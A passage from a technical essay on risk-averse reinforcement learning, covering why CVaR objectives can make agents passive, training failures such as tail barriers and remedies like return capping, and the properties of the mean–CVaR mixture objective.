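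The trained cars did not freeze, since they could wait for a safer moment. They drove more slowly at lower α, but in the reported comparisons the fastest setting averaged 9 to 10 seconds and the most comfortable one 11 to 12. A car trained to maximise the mean took 20 seconds or more, so risk aversion was not the main cause of slow driving in this experiment.

A penalty for delay makes waiting less attractive. If running out of time scored −0.5 in the single choice above, the car would go whenever p was below 3.75%. Kamran and colleagues cite an earlier study by Isele and co-authors in which higher penalties for running out of time made an automated car faster but riskier.

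Risk aversion can make physical robots passive too. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot with adjustable risk sensitivity and commanded it to climb steps. In hardware tests with a 41 cm step, the robot in its risk-averse setting refused on about 86% of attempts, often standing in front of the step and ignoring the command. These tests used the Wang measure, which reweights the whole distribution smoothly instead of cutting it off at a quantile, so they show the effect of risk aversion in general, not of CVaR in particular.

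That refusal was sensible, because under the risk-neutral and risk-seeking settings the robot always attempted the step and failed. On a 27 cm step, the risk-averse robot refused 25% of the time and succeeded 25% of the time, while the risk-seeking robot never refused and succeeded 62.5% of the time. Each condition had only seven or eight attempts, but the results suggest that caution that is sensible on one obstacle can lower the success rate on another.

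Even without any risk measure, Schneider and colleagues saw a robot stop walking. It learned to stand still when they set the reward for following commands to zero, leaving the rewards that had competed with it, including one for staying upright. Overly cautious exploration can also make an agent passive. In a maze in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it leads a risk-averse agent to take neither path to the goal. Showing that inaction has the best CVaR therefore requires comparing the CVaR of standing still with that of a competent policy.

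If that comparison favours doing nothing, the designer can check whether the reward leaves out a real harm from inaction, such as a late delivery or an untreated patient, and correct the objective by adding it. For C and D, a penalty of more than 1 for idleness would be enough to start the machine. But if idleness does no harm, the penalty is artificial, and its size is unrelated to the average gain of 47.45 that the operator gives up. The objective would have to include that gain directly.

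## Blindness to success during training

An agent may fail to learn a CVaR-optimal policy even when that policy is excellent. With the usual training method, the agent learns only from the worst episodes in each batch, so it can repeatedly try a good strategy without becoming more likely to use it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". It comes from the training method, not the objective, although the trained agent may look just as passive as one for which inaction really has the best CVaR.

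### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy-gradient method represents the policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. In state s, the policy chooses action a with probability π_θ(a|s). The method updates θ after each batch of N episodes. For CVaR, the standard estimate of the best direction for the update, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues published in 2015, is

∇CVaR ≈ (1/(αN)) Σᵢ 1{Rᵢ ≤ q̂} (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ).

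Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q̂ is the α-quantile of the returns in the batch, which estimates the threshold η. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the steps of an episode and gives the direction that makes the episode's actions more probable.

The weight Rᵢ − q̂ is never positive for the episodes that the indicator selects, so the update makes the actions in those episodes less probable, in proportion to how far their returns fell below the threshold. Other actions become more probable as a result, whether or not they led to good episodes. A gradient for the mean uses every episode, so the actions in a successful episode become more probable.

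With N = 400 and α = 5%, at most 19 episodes have a non-zero weight, so the estimate is noisy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the estimate's variance to at most α times its original value, which is at least a twentyfold reduction at α = 5%.

### Tail barriers

Noise slows learning, but identical returns in the tail can stop it. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the quantile of its return is the same at every level up to β, meaning that the worst possible return has a probability of at least β.

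If β is greater than α, a batch will usually contain at least αN episodes with return v, so q̂ equals v. Episodes that returned more than v have an indicator of 0, and episodes that returned exactly v have a weight of v − v = 0. Every term in the sum is therefore zero, and θ stays the same.

The problem would remain even if CVaR were estimated exactly. The policy's true CVaR is v, and it stays v after any sufficiently small change to θ, because the probability of v still exceeds α. The policy therefore ties with all its neighbours, although a more distant policy may be far better. Such barriers are common with discrete rewards. Greenberg and colleagues note that earlier analyses often overlooked them because they assumed continuous rewards.

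The program can still escape by luck. If a batch happens to contain fewer than αN episodes with return v, q̂ rises above v and the gradient pushes the policy away from the barrier. Theorem 1 of Greenberg and colleagues limits the probability that this happens at any of the next n training steps to at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

An escape requires at least a fraction 1 − α of the batch to return more than v, but the expected fraction is at most 1 − β. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average differs from its expected value, gives the exponential term for one step. If no escape occurs, the policy doesn't change, so the same bound applies to the next step, and adding the bounds for all the steps gives the factor n.

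For n = 10⁶, α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, below the 10⁻⁷ that Greenberg and colleagues state. A batch then contains 100 barrier episodes on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.7, and an escape requires 19 or fewer.

The bound is much less informative for narrow barriers. With β = 0.10 and the other values unchanged, it exceeds 1 from the eighth step onwards. The actual probability of escape is below one in 1,000 per step, so such a barrier can delay training for a long time, but not for a million steps.

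Larger batches make an escape less likely, because a large sample is less likely to deviate far from its average. Many training programs use momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates and keeps the policy moving when the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues found that this was not enough in their experiments, because the earlier updates had led the policy to the barrier.

### The Guarded Maze

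Their main demonstration is a simulated maze in which an agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and earns 16 points for reaching a fixed target. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges a random fee, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the zone. The expected fee of 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 is less than the points lost on the extra steps, so the short path has the better mean. But the fee averages about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings, so the long path has the better CVaR at α = 5%.

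Greenberg and colleagues trained each agent for 250 steps with 400 episodes per step. At first, about 70% of episodes took the short path and 10% took the long one. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But none of the long-path episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

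An episode that reaches neither the target nor the guard returns exactly −32. After about ten training steps, in most batches the worst 5% consisted entirely of such episodes and the gradient was zero. Momentum accounted for most of the later changes in the policy. In the 30th batch, as many as 90% of episodes returned −32.

| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
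| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Learning the whole return distribution and maximising its CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The agent that stays away from both the guard and the target has a CVaR of −32, compared with −63 for the policy with the best mean. That improvement looks like successful risk aversion, but the last row shows that a policy with a much better CVaR was available, with a mean only 2 points below the best. The third row shows that the problem also occurs outside policy gradient methods.

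The 32-point limit on step costs affects this result. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that the limit gives wandering a better CVaR than the short path, which makes a CVaR learner less likely to settle on the short path. They removed the limit and trained with the standard CVaR gradient six times, but the agent never learned to reach the target.

### Driving and server allocation

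Greenberg and colleagues also simulated a car that must follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without colliding. The leader chooses a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so hard braking occurs in about 4% of episodes. At α = 1%, the standard CVaR gradient produced a policy with a worse CVaR than training on the mean did. Their method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with these baselines. The car trained with it kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less often, and avoided the rare collisions.

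In the third experiment, an agent runs between 3 and 10 servers for an hour and pays for both the servers and the time users wait. A surge doubles the rate of requests once every 72 hours on average. At α = 1%, the agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient always ran 8 servers. The agent trained with the method of Greenberg and colleagues ran 5 by default and added more during surges. Its CVaR cost was 17% lower than the standard agent's, and its average cost was 33% lower. An agent trained on the mean ran 4 servers by default. Compared with that agent, the one trained with the new method had a 7% higher average cost but a 44% lower CVaR cost.

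Running 8 servers by default was a failure of training rather than a consequence of CVaR's indifference to ordinary hours. Surges occur in about 1.4% of hours, which is enough to fill a 1% tail, so ordinary hours can fall entirely outside it. But the agent also pays for its default servers during surges, so running fewer by default improved the CVaR as well as the mean.

### Letting good episodes into the update

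Training can avoid a barrier by starting at a less demanding risk level. Greenberg and colleagues replace α in the gradient with a level α′ that starts near 1, where the objective is the mean, and falls linearly to α over the first 80% of training. At the start, no barrier can be wider than α′, so the update includes successful episodes.

By itself, this "soft risk" failed in the Guarded Maze. The agent learned the short path while α′ was high, and by the time α′ was low enough to penalise the guard, it had stopped trying the long path. Pretraining on the mean has the same drawback.

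Greenberg and colleagues therefore also make the training conditions harsher. Their program adjusts the simulator to produce the conditions found in the worst episodes, such as a guard being present or a high fee, more often. Each episode gets a weight that corrects for how much more or less likely its conditions have become, and 20% of episodes in the maze still come from the original conditions. The agent can then learn from the early updates both that the long path reaches the target and that the short path is dangerous. The method needed both parts, because harsher conditions without soft risk left the agent blind to success.

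It also needs control over the training conditions. A simulator usually allows this, and someone collecting driving data can choose the time of day, but many environments do not allow it. Mead and colleagues add that gradually changing the risk level may leave the agent stuck at the policy with the best mean when that policy is very different from the CVaR-optimal one.

Luo and colleagues avoid the need for a special simulator by building a risk-neutral policy into the agent's own. Their policy is

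π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is trained to maximise the mean, π′ is trained on CVaR, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. This is a mixture of policies, and the objective remains pure CVaR. The risk-neutral part reaches high returns from the start, which shrinks the stretch of identical failures at the bottom. It can also learn from every episode.

The approach suits tasks that call for caution only in some states. In Luo and colleagues' version of the maze, the safe and risky routes need different actions only at the start, and after training w was high only near the start. In two simulated robot tasks with noisy rewards on one side of the starting point, the agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient stayed near the start, while the agent trained with the mixture moved away from the noisy side.

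### Turning CVaR into an ordinary mean

Return capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, keeps every episode but replaces each return R with min(R, C) for some cap C. It then maximises the mean of the capped returns, which is the same as using a utility function that is flat above C. If C is the α-quantile of a CVaR-optimal policy's returns, any policy that maximises this mean is also CVaR-optimal.

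To prove this, Mead and colleagues write the capped mean as an average over quantiles:

E[min(R, C)] = ∫₀¹ min(q_β(R), C) dβ.

The quantile levels from 0 to α contribute at most α times the best possible CVaR to the capped mean, and the levels above α contribute at most (1 − α)C. The CVaR-optimal policy reaches both limits because its quantiles are at most C up to level α and at least C beyond it. Any other policy with the same capped mean must also reach both limits, so it is also CVaR-optimal.

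A cap above the barrier restores the learning signal. Suppose most episodes in a maze return −32 and the cap is −10. Each percentage point of probability that moves from −32 to −10 or higher raises the capped mean by 0.22, even if failures still fill the whole tail. If the cap were −32, all these returns would count as −32 and the signal would disappear.

Since nobody knows the right cap in advance, the program gradually moves it towards the current policy's quantile, but never below a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed the optimal policy's quantile. Mead and colleagues usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

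Capping also allows a separate reward for each step. Muni and colleagues derive a similar reward from the classical method of Bäuerle and Ott, which rewards the agent only at the end of the episode, by subtracting the shortfall below the threshold. A single reward after a long episode gives little information about which action caused the shortfall. Muni and colleagues also prove that the classical recursion for state values has only one bounded solution, zero everywhere, which cannot rank actions.

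They instead give the agent a reward at each step equal to minus the change in the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is −20 and an episode's original rewards are −10, −15 and −10. The running totals are −10, −25 and −35, so the shortfall goes from 0 to 5 to 15. The agent receives 0, −5 and −10, which add up to minus the final shortfall.

Without discounting, return capping gives the same reward at each step as this redistribution, since min(R, C) equals C minus the shortfall of R below C. But return capping estimates one threshold during training. Muni and colleagues instead learn the best actions for a grid of thresholds and select one afterwards, so one training run yields policies for every α.

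Muni and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges to the best solution on the grid if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They tested it with 5,000 thresholds on a small map where a robot is penalized 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater. Over ten runs, the learned values converged after about 50,000 iterations to those they had computed from the exact model. The robot entered fewer craters as α fell. Results varied more between runs when α was between 0.5 and 0.6, where the preferred route changes. These tests stored a separate value for every state, action and threshold, which is impractical for large problems.

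### Quantile gradients and the comparisons between methods

A third approach uses the definition of CVaR as an average of quantiles. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(R) + ω E[q_β(R)], with β uniform between 0 and α,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The second expectation is itself equal to CVaR, so the objective is the same for every ω. What changes is the gradient. A quantile of the return, unlike CVaR, has a step-by-step recursion that can use all the data, including successful episodes. The program computes the first term with the standard CVaR gradient and the second with this recursion.

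The 2025 and 2026 experiments show clear gains over the standard gradient, but their results differ on how reliable return capping is. Mead and colleagues compared three methods in the Guarded Maze without the limit on step costs, training each one six times. One was a CVaR version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that restricts the size of each update.

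| Method | Long path (best CVaR) | Short path | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR version of PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

They also tested a six-round betting game that starts with 16 tokens. The player gains the stake with probability 80% and otherwise loses it. The optimal policy at α = 20% gains 16 tokens at its 20% quantile, but training with the standard CVaR gradient produced a policy that bet almost nothing. That policy did not have the best CVaR, so its refusal to bet was a training failure. Return capping did much better.

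Return capping proved sensitive to the minimum cap. In both of Mead and colleagues' mazes, setting the minimum to the optimal policy's quantile, the value the proof requires, worked worse than a low minimum. With a high cap, the agent tended to settle on the short path before discovering the long one. In a simulated moon landing, a minimum just above the CVaR of doing nothing did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of the policy with the best mean, and learning that policy took an extra 400,000 simulation steps.

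In Mead and colleagues' landing task, touching down on the right gave a bonus of 70 along with a large random reward or penalty. Return capping learned to land on the safer left side. The policy mixture of Luo and colleagues learned the risk-neutral behaviour, even though Mead and colleagues had given it a trained risk-neutral policy. The best risk-neutral and risk-averse actions differ in this task, so the mixture's risk-neutral part can interfere with learning the risk-averse ones.

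Luo and Delage ran each method ten times on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update. In their maze, at α = 10%, the standard CVaR gradient failed, return capping reached high returns but did not always take the safe path, and the quantile method settled quickly on the safe path. In a landing task without the bonus, at α = 20%, only the quantile method landed on the safe side almost every time, and it had the best CVaR. It also combined high returns with caution in a balancing task.

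The maze comparison may be unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage set the cap at the optimal policy's quantile, which performed poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates in their own method converge from an arbitrary starting policy. They suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which would leave the standard CVaR gradient and its convergence properties.

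### Neither path under a cost constraint

An agent can miss a good policy even when it maximizes mean reward and CVaR only limits a separate cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* examines this in a version of the Guarded Maze where the CVaR of cost at α = 5% must not exceed 5. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long path always costs 4. Only the long path reaches the target within the limit.

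The baseline agent, trained with the Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, learned the long path in six of ten runs when the guard appeared with probability 15%, and in three of ten when the probability was 10%. It could get stuck taking neither path. The proposed explanation is that the agent explored too cautiously because it overestimated the cost of the long path.

Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) remedies this by training several estimates of reward and cost and using the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. While exploring, the agent favours actions whose reward might be high and whose cost might be low. The success rates rose to 100% and 80%. The agents also had help from a bonus of 1 in the maze's upper-right corner, meant to draw them towards the long path.

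The gains were less clear in larger tasks. In a navigation task with a limit on the CVaR of cost at 25%, the average reward was 32.8 with ORAC and 32.1 with the baseline, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In a building-energy simulation, ORAC raised the reward from about −1,418 to −1,299, and both agents met the cost limit. ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safety during training.

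### What better training leaves unchanged

The remedies for a pure CVaR objective make its optimum easier to find, but they don't change how it ranks policies, so A and B still tie at −100. If return capping uses the value from the proof, also −100, every return of both policies becomes −100. Training that starts with a neutral risk level may happen to lead to B, because the early updates favour a higher mean and the later ones don't push the policy away from B, but the final objective still scores A and B equally.

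For C and D, more reliable training makes the passive outcome more certain. If α′ falls gradually from 100% to 5%, running the machine has the better CVaR until α′ reaches 5.1%, and leaving it off has the better CVaR below that. An imperfect training program might stop at D, but one that finds the optimum will switch the machine off.

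## The mean–CVaR mixture

Better training leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an operator who wants B rather than A, and D rather than C, has to change the objective. The simplest change is to include some of the mean. The mean–CVaR mixture scores a policy by

J(R) = (1 − w) E[R] + w CVaR_α(R),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on CVaR. At w = 0 the mixture is the mean, and at w = 1 it is pure CVaR.

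Some authors write the same objective with a multiplier instead of a weight. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) minimises the expected loss plus ρ times the CVaR of the loss, where ρ is positive. Dividing this sum by 1 + ρ doesn't change the best portfolio and gives the mixture with w = ρ/(1 + ρ), so a multiplier of 1 corresponds to w = 0.5 and a multiplier of 19 to w = 0.95.

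The table gives the scores of the four policies at α = 5%.

| Policy | Mixture at weight w | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: −100 with probability 5%, else 0 | −5 − 95w | −28.75 | −52.5 | −90.5 | −99.05 |
| B: −100 with probability 5%, else +50 | 42.5 − 142.5w | 6.88 | −28.75 | −85.75 | −98.58 |
| C: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: −1 with probability 5%, else +50 | 47.45 − 48.45w | 35.34 | 23.23 | 3.85 | −0.52 |

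B leads A by 47.5 × (1 − w), so B wins at every w below 1. D beats C at every w below about 0.979. The general rule for an activity with a positive mean and a negative CVaR is that it beats a certain 0 when w is below

w* = E[R] / (E[R] − CVaR_α(R)).

This critical weight is 0.979 for D but only 0.298 for B, so at w = 0.5 an operator would rather switch the machine off than run it under B. Under the mixture, the choice to switch off therefore depends on the size of the gain, which it does not under pure CVaR for a loss this frequent. If D's usual return were 2 instead of 50, its mean would be 1.85 and its critical weight would fall to 0.649.

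A weight just below 1 breaks the tie between A and B in theory, but sampling noise can hide the difference. In the earlier sample of 400 episodes, where A has 18 breakdowns and B has 22, the estimated CVaRs are −90 for A and −100 for B, and the sample means are −4.5 and 41.75. A program that maximises the mixture ranks B first if w is below about 0.82 and A first if w is above that.

Blending can also make estimates of the best portfolio more precise. *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) considers weighted averages of CVaR at many levels, in a setting where every level has the same best portfolio. No single fixed level gives the most precise estimate. CVaR at an extreme level depends on a few tail observations, and the other levels add information that reduces the noise.

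### Weights on the quantiles

The mean gives every quantile of the return a weight of 1, while CVaR gives the quantiles up to level α a weight of 1/α and the others a weight of zero. The mixture is therefore

J(R) = ∫₀¹ φ(β) q_β(R) dβ, with φ(β) = 1 − w + w/α for β ≤ α, and φ(β) = 1 − w for β > α.

At w = 0.5 and α = 5%, the weight is 10.5 in the tail and 0.5 in the body, so a tail outcome counts 21 times as much as an equally likely body outcome. The tail as a whole receives 0.05 × 10.5 = 52.5% of the weight and the body 47.5%, so the score is 0.525 times the average tail return plus 0.475 times the average body return. For B this gives −52.5 + 23.75 = −28.75, as in the table.

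The mixture is therefore one of the spectral risk measures that Baule criticised. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) introduced this family and proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when its weights are never negative, never increase from a worse quantile to a better one, and sum to one. Value at risk fails the second condition because it puts all its weight on the α-quantile and none on the worse ones. The mixture meets all three conditions for every w from 0 to 1. If w were above 1, the body would have a negative weight, and an improvement in ordinary episodes would lower the score.

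Acerbi also noted that an investor who wants to distinguish portfolios that differ outside the tail may find CVaR unsatisfactory at every level, and should put some weight on every quantile. The mixture is the simplest way to do so. In *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk*, Acerbi and Simonetti (2002) extended the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev to all spectral measures and found that it needs one threshold for each jump in the weights. If the weights differ for each of N scenarios, the formula needs N − 1 thresholds. The mixture's weights jump only at α, so it needs one threshold, as CVaR does.

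### A utility function with two slopes

Substituting the threshold formula for CVaR gives

J(R) = max over η of { wη + E[(1 − w)R − (w/α)(η − R)₊] }.

For a fixed η, the mixture is an expected utility. The utility function rises by 1 − w for each unit of return above η and by 1 − w + w/α for each unit below it. With w = 0.5 and α = 5%, the slopes are 0.5 and 10.5. Pure CVaR (w = 1) has slopes of 0 and 20, and B ties with A because the utility is flat above η. Only the CVaR term contains η, so the best η is still the α-quantile.

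In *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) study a wide class of risk measures with a threshold of this kind, and they interpret the threshold as an advance payment towards an uncertain loss. Under pure CVaR at 5%, each unit of loss beyond the payment costs 20, and any unused part of the payment is wasted. Under the mixture at w = 0.5, each uncovered unit costs 10.5, and half of any unused payment is refunded. Gains are treated like unused payment. With an advance payment of 0, policy B's breakdowns cost 0.05 × 100 × 10.5 = 52.5, and its ordinary episodes bring a refund of 0.95 × 50 × 0.5 = 23.75. The net cost is 28.75, the negative of policy B's score.

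### A weaker adversary

In the worst-case definition of CVaR, an adversary can multiply the probability of each outcome by any factor between 0 and 1/α. The mixture applies this distortion with weight w and keeps the original probabilities with weight 1 − w, so the combined factor lies between 1 − w and 1 − w + w/α, or between 0.5 and 10.5 in the example. For B, the adversary raises the probability of a breakdown from 5% to 52.5% and lowers the probability of +50 from 95% to 47.5%, the lowest value allowed.

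The mixture is coherent because, as Acerbi showed, any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. By Shapiro and Ugurlu's criterion, a coherent measure whose weights are always positive is strictly monotone, so the mixture is strictly monotone at any w below 1. This also follows from the formula. If one policy is never worse than another and sometimes better, its mean is strictly higher and its CVaR is at least as high, so its score is higher.

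Adding a risk term to the mean can break even ordinary monotonicity. Blier-Wong and colleagues give an example with the variance, the traditional measure of risk in finance. In terms of returns, their gamble pays 0 or −4 with equal probability, so its mean is −2 and its variance is 4. Its mean minus its variance is −6, which ranks it below a certain loss of 4, although it never loses more than 4. Under the mean–CVaR mixture at α = 5%, the gamble scores between −4 and −2, depending on w, so it never ranks below the certain loss.

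If B returned 0 or 100 with equal probability instead of its usual 50, neither its mean nor its CVaR would change, so the mixture would still give both versions the same score. Spreading out the losses within the tail also has no effect if their average stays the same. The mixture depends only on the averages of the tail and the body. A decision-maker who also cares about variation within either one needs weights that keep falling as outcomes improve, such as those of the score based on Gini's mean difference.

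### What a good body can buy

Under pure CVaR at 5%, no gain can compensate for a loss that has a probability of 5% or more, but under the mixture a large enough gain always can. At w = 0.5, a 5% chance of losing 1,000 contributes −525 to the score, and each unit of return in the other 95% of episodes contributes 0.475. An agent that maximises the mixture chooses this gamble over a certain 0 when that return exceeds 525/0.475, or about 1,105.

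The table shows the ordinary return that makes a chance of losing 1,000 acceptable, for α = 5% and w = 0.5.

| Probability of losing 1,000 | Mean | Mixture | Pure CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.6 | 20.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 117 | 250 |
| 4% | 42 | 724 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 53 | 1,105 | never |
| 10% | 111 | 1,222 | never |

For losses rarer than α, the mixture is equivalent to maximising the mean after multiplying the probability of the loss by 10.5, whereas pure CVaR multiplies it by 20. Under both objectives, high enough ordinary returns can therefore offset a rare disaster, and the mixture requires roughly half as much compensation. Only when the probability of the loss reaches α does pure CVaR ignore ordinary returns entirely, while the mixture still counts them.

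The price depends on w. For a loss that exactly fills the tail, the ordinary return must exceed the loss by the factor

k = (w + α(1 − w)) / ((1 − α)(1 − w)).

At α = 5%, this exchange rate is about 0.17 for w = 0.1, 1.1 for w = 0.5, 9.5 for w = 0.9 and 104 for w = 0.99. A designer can also choose the exchange rate first and solve the formula for w. For example, requiring the ordinary return to be at least ten times the loss means setting w to at least about 0.904. The exchange rate is a better guide than w itself, because describing w = 0.5 as an even compromise doesn't show how much loss the body can offset.

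The exchange rate between tail losses and ordinary return is the same at every scale. If a 5% chance of losing 1,000 is acceptable for an ordinary return of 1,110, so is a 5% chance of losing a million for 1.11 million. The ordinary return needed to make a policy acceptable depends only on its average loss in the tail. A policy that loses 10,000 with probability 0.5% and returns 0 in the rest of the 5% tail has the same tail average as one that loses 1,000 throughout the tail, so both need the same ordinary return.

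Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers represent. If the gains and losses are both money and fall on the same person, a fixed exchange rate may be what the decision-maker wants. For a car that saves minutes on ordinary journeys and collides on bad ones, the rate implies that enough saved minutes justify any frequency of collisions, unless the designer sets the collision penalty with this trade in mind. No weight on CVaR below 1 rules out the trade, whereas a constraint on CVaR sets a limit that holds however much the mean improves.

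### The jump from everything to nothing

Like CVaR, the mixture also has the awkward property that the best stake is either the largest available or zero, because the mean and the CVaR of a gamble are both proportional to the stake, and so is the mixture.

Take a single stage of the betting game of Rigter and colleagues, in which the player has 5 units and can stake any part of them. The mean gain per unit staked is 0.95 and the CVaR is −1, so each unit staked adds

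0.95(1 − w) − w = 0.95 − 1.95w

to the score. This is positive for w below about 0.487 and negative above it. At w = 0.48, the player stakes all 5 units, with a mean of 9.75 and a CVaR of 0. At w = 0.49, the player stakes nothing and keeps 5 for certain. A stake of 2 units would give a mean of 6.9 and a CVaR of 3, which many people would consider a sensible compromise, but no weight selects it. At the critical weight itself, all stakes tie.

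In *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems*, Brandtner (2013) showed that investors who trade off the mean against any spectral risk measure tend towards such corner solutions. Diversification is never optimal when a risk-free asset exists, and only limited diversification is optimal without one.

Santos, Righi and Horta (2022), in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures*, restate Brandtner's result with the exact threshold. An investor first finds the best combination of risky assets, known as the tangency portfolio. An investor who can't borrow then puts all the money into this portfolio if its extra mean return divided by its extra risk exceeds w/(1 − w), and otherwise into the risk-free asset. An investor who can borrow at the risk-free rate either buys none of the portfolio or borrows without limit to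 buy it.

If the risky portfolio is the normally distributed investment from the scaling argument, its average return is 5 percentage points above the safe rate, its standard deviation is 15 points and its CVaR is about 26 points below the safe rate. The ratio is then 5/26 and the critical weight is about 0.16. An investor with w = 0.16 puts everything into the risky portfolio, while an investor with w = 0.17, or with the moderate-looking w = 0.5, holds only the safe asset.

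By contrast, under the traditional objective, the mean minus λ/2 times the variance, the best share in the risky portfolio is its extra mean return divided by λ times its variance. For the same portfolio, the share falls smoothly from 56% at λ = 4 to 28% at λ = 8. It is never zero as long as the extra mean return is positive.

The difference comes from how each measure defines diversification. Two assets are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions, so neither can offset the other's losses. For such assets, a spectral measure of the combined risk equals the sum of the separate risks. Santos and colleagues note that a risk-free asset is comonotonic with every other asset because it never moves. Mixing a risky portfolio with cash therefore brings no diversification benefit under a spectral measure. Brandtner describes this as a regulatory concept of diversification, which differs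 fundamentally from the trade-off between reward and risk in mean–variance analysis.

An earlier result by Acerbi and Simonetti looks more favourable to the mixture. They call a portfolio optimal if no other is at least as good in both mean and risk and strictly better in one, and they prove that the optimal portfolios are the ones that optimise the mixture for some weight. In the betting example, every stake from 0 to 5 is optimal in this sense, but they all maximise the mixture at the same weight, w = 0.487, so the mixture can't be used to choose among them. The two results are compatible, but Brandtner's matters more to someone who has to choose a portfolio by picking a weight.

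When a designer chooses among a few separate policies, the mixture can also fail to select a compromise between mean and CVaR at any weight. Suppose one policy always returns 0, another has a mean of 10 and a CVaR of −10, and a third has a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −5. The third beats the safe policy only if w is below 0.444, and it beats the risky one only if w is above 0.545. No weight therefore selects it, although it has a better mean than the safe policy and a better CVaR than the risky one. Acerbi and Simonetti's equivalence holds for portfolios because investors can blend them in any proportion, which is not always possible with policies.

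### Objectives that scale a stake gradually

Cillo and Delquié (2013), in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, consider two extremes unrealistic. Under expected utility or mean–variance analysis, an investor always puts some money into a risky asset with a favourable mean, while an investor who combines the mean with Gini's measure of dispersion will "always plunge". Their model subtracts from the mean a penalty for the difference between every pair of possible outcomes. If the penalty function H grows faster for larger differences, an investor stays out of poor gambles and invests gradually more in better ones.

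For example, suppose a bet gains 2 or loses 1 per unit staked, with equal probability. A stake of x has a mean of 0.5x, and its two outcomes differ by 3x. In Cillo and Delquié's model, the score is 0.5x − 0.25 H(3x), so the best stake is where the slope of H reaches two-thirds. If the slope is already steeper than that at zero, the investor doesn't bet. If it starts at one-half and rises continuously past two-thirds, the investor stakes a moderate amount.

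It is also possible to get moderate stakes while keeping CVaR. The mixture equals the mean minus w times the gap between the mean and CVaR. Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, study a wider family, which in terms of returns is

E[R] − g(E[R] − CVaR_α(R)),

where g(0) = 0 and g never falls and never rises by more than its argument does. The last condition keeps the score monotone. The mixture is the case where g is a straight line with slope w. When g bends upwards, the implied weight on CVaR grows with the gap, so small risks get a low weight and large ones a high weight.

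In the one-stage bet, the gap is 1.95 per unit staked. If the slope of g is one-tenth of the gap, capped at 0.9, the player raises the stake until the slope reaches 0.487, at a gap of 4.87 and a stake of about 2.5 units. The drawback is that the score is no longer positively homogeneous. If the player counts money in cents instead of euros and keeps the same g, the best stake changes, so the designer has to choose a scale as well as a weight.

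### Axioms that lead to the mixture

The mixture might seem to be one of many reasonable ways to combine the mean and CVaR. Two sets of axioms single it out.

Han and colleagues start from an aversion to losses that coincide. They call two positions concentrated if both have their worst outcomes during a fixed stress event of probability α, such as a severe storm. The positions could be two investments or two robots working in the same weather. Concentration aversion requires that a concentrated pair never score better than any other pair with the same individual distributions.

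Any score that satisfies this requirement depends only on CVaR and the mean. The proof rearranges outcomes without changing the score. Suppose a policy returns −150 with probability 2.5%, −50 with probability 2.5% and +50 otherwise. Each return is the sum of two equal halves, which are −75 or −25 in the tail. Swapping the −75 and −25 outcomes of one half doesn't change its distribution, and both halves still have their worst outcomes in the same 5% of episodes. Since the halves are concentrated before and after the swap, neither arrangement can score better than the other. After the swap, the halves add up to −100 throughout the tail, which gives policy B, so the original policy must have the same score as B.

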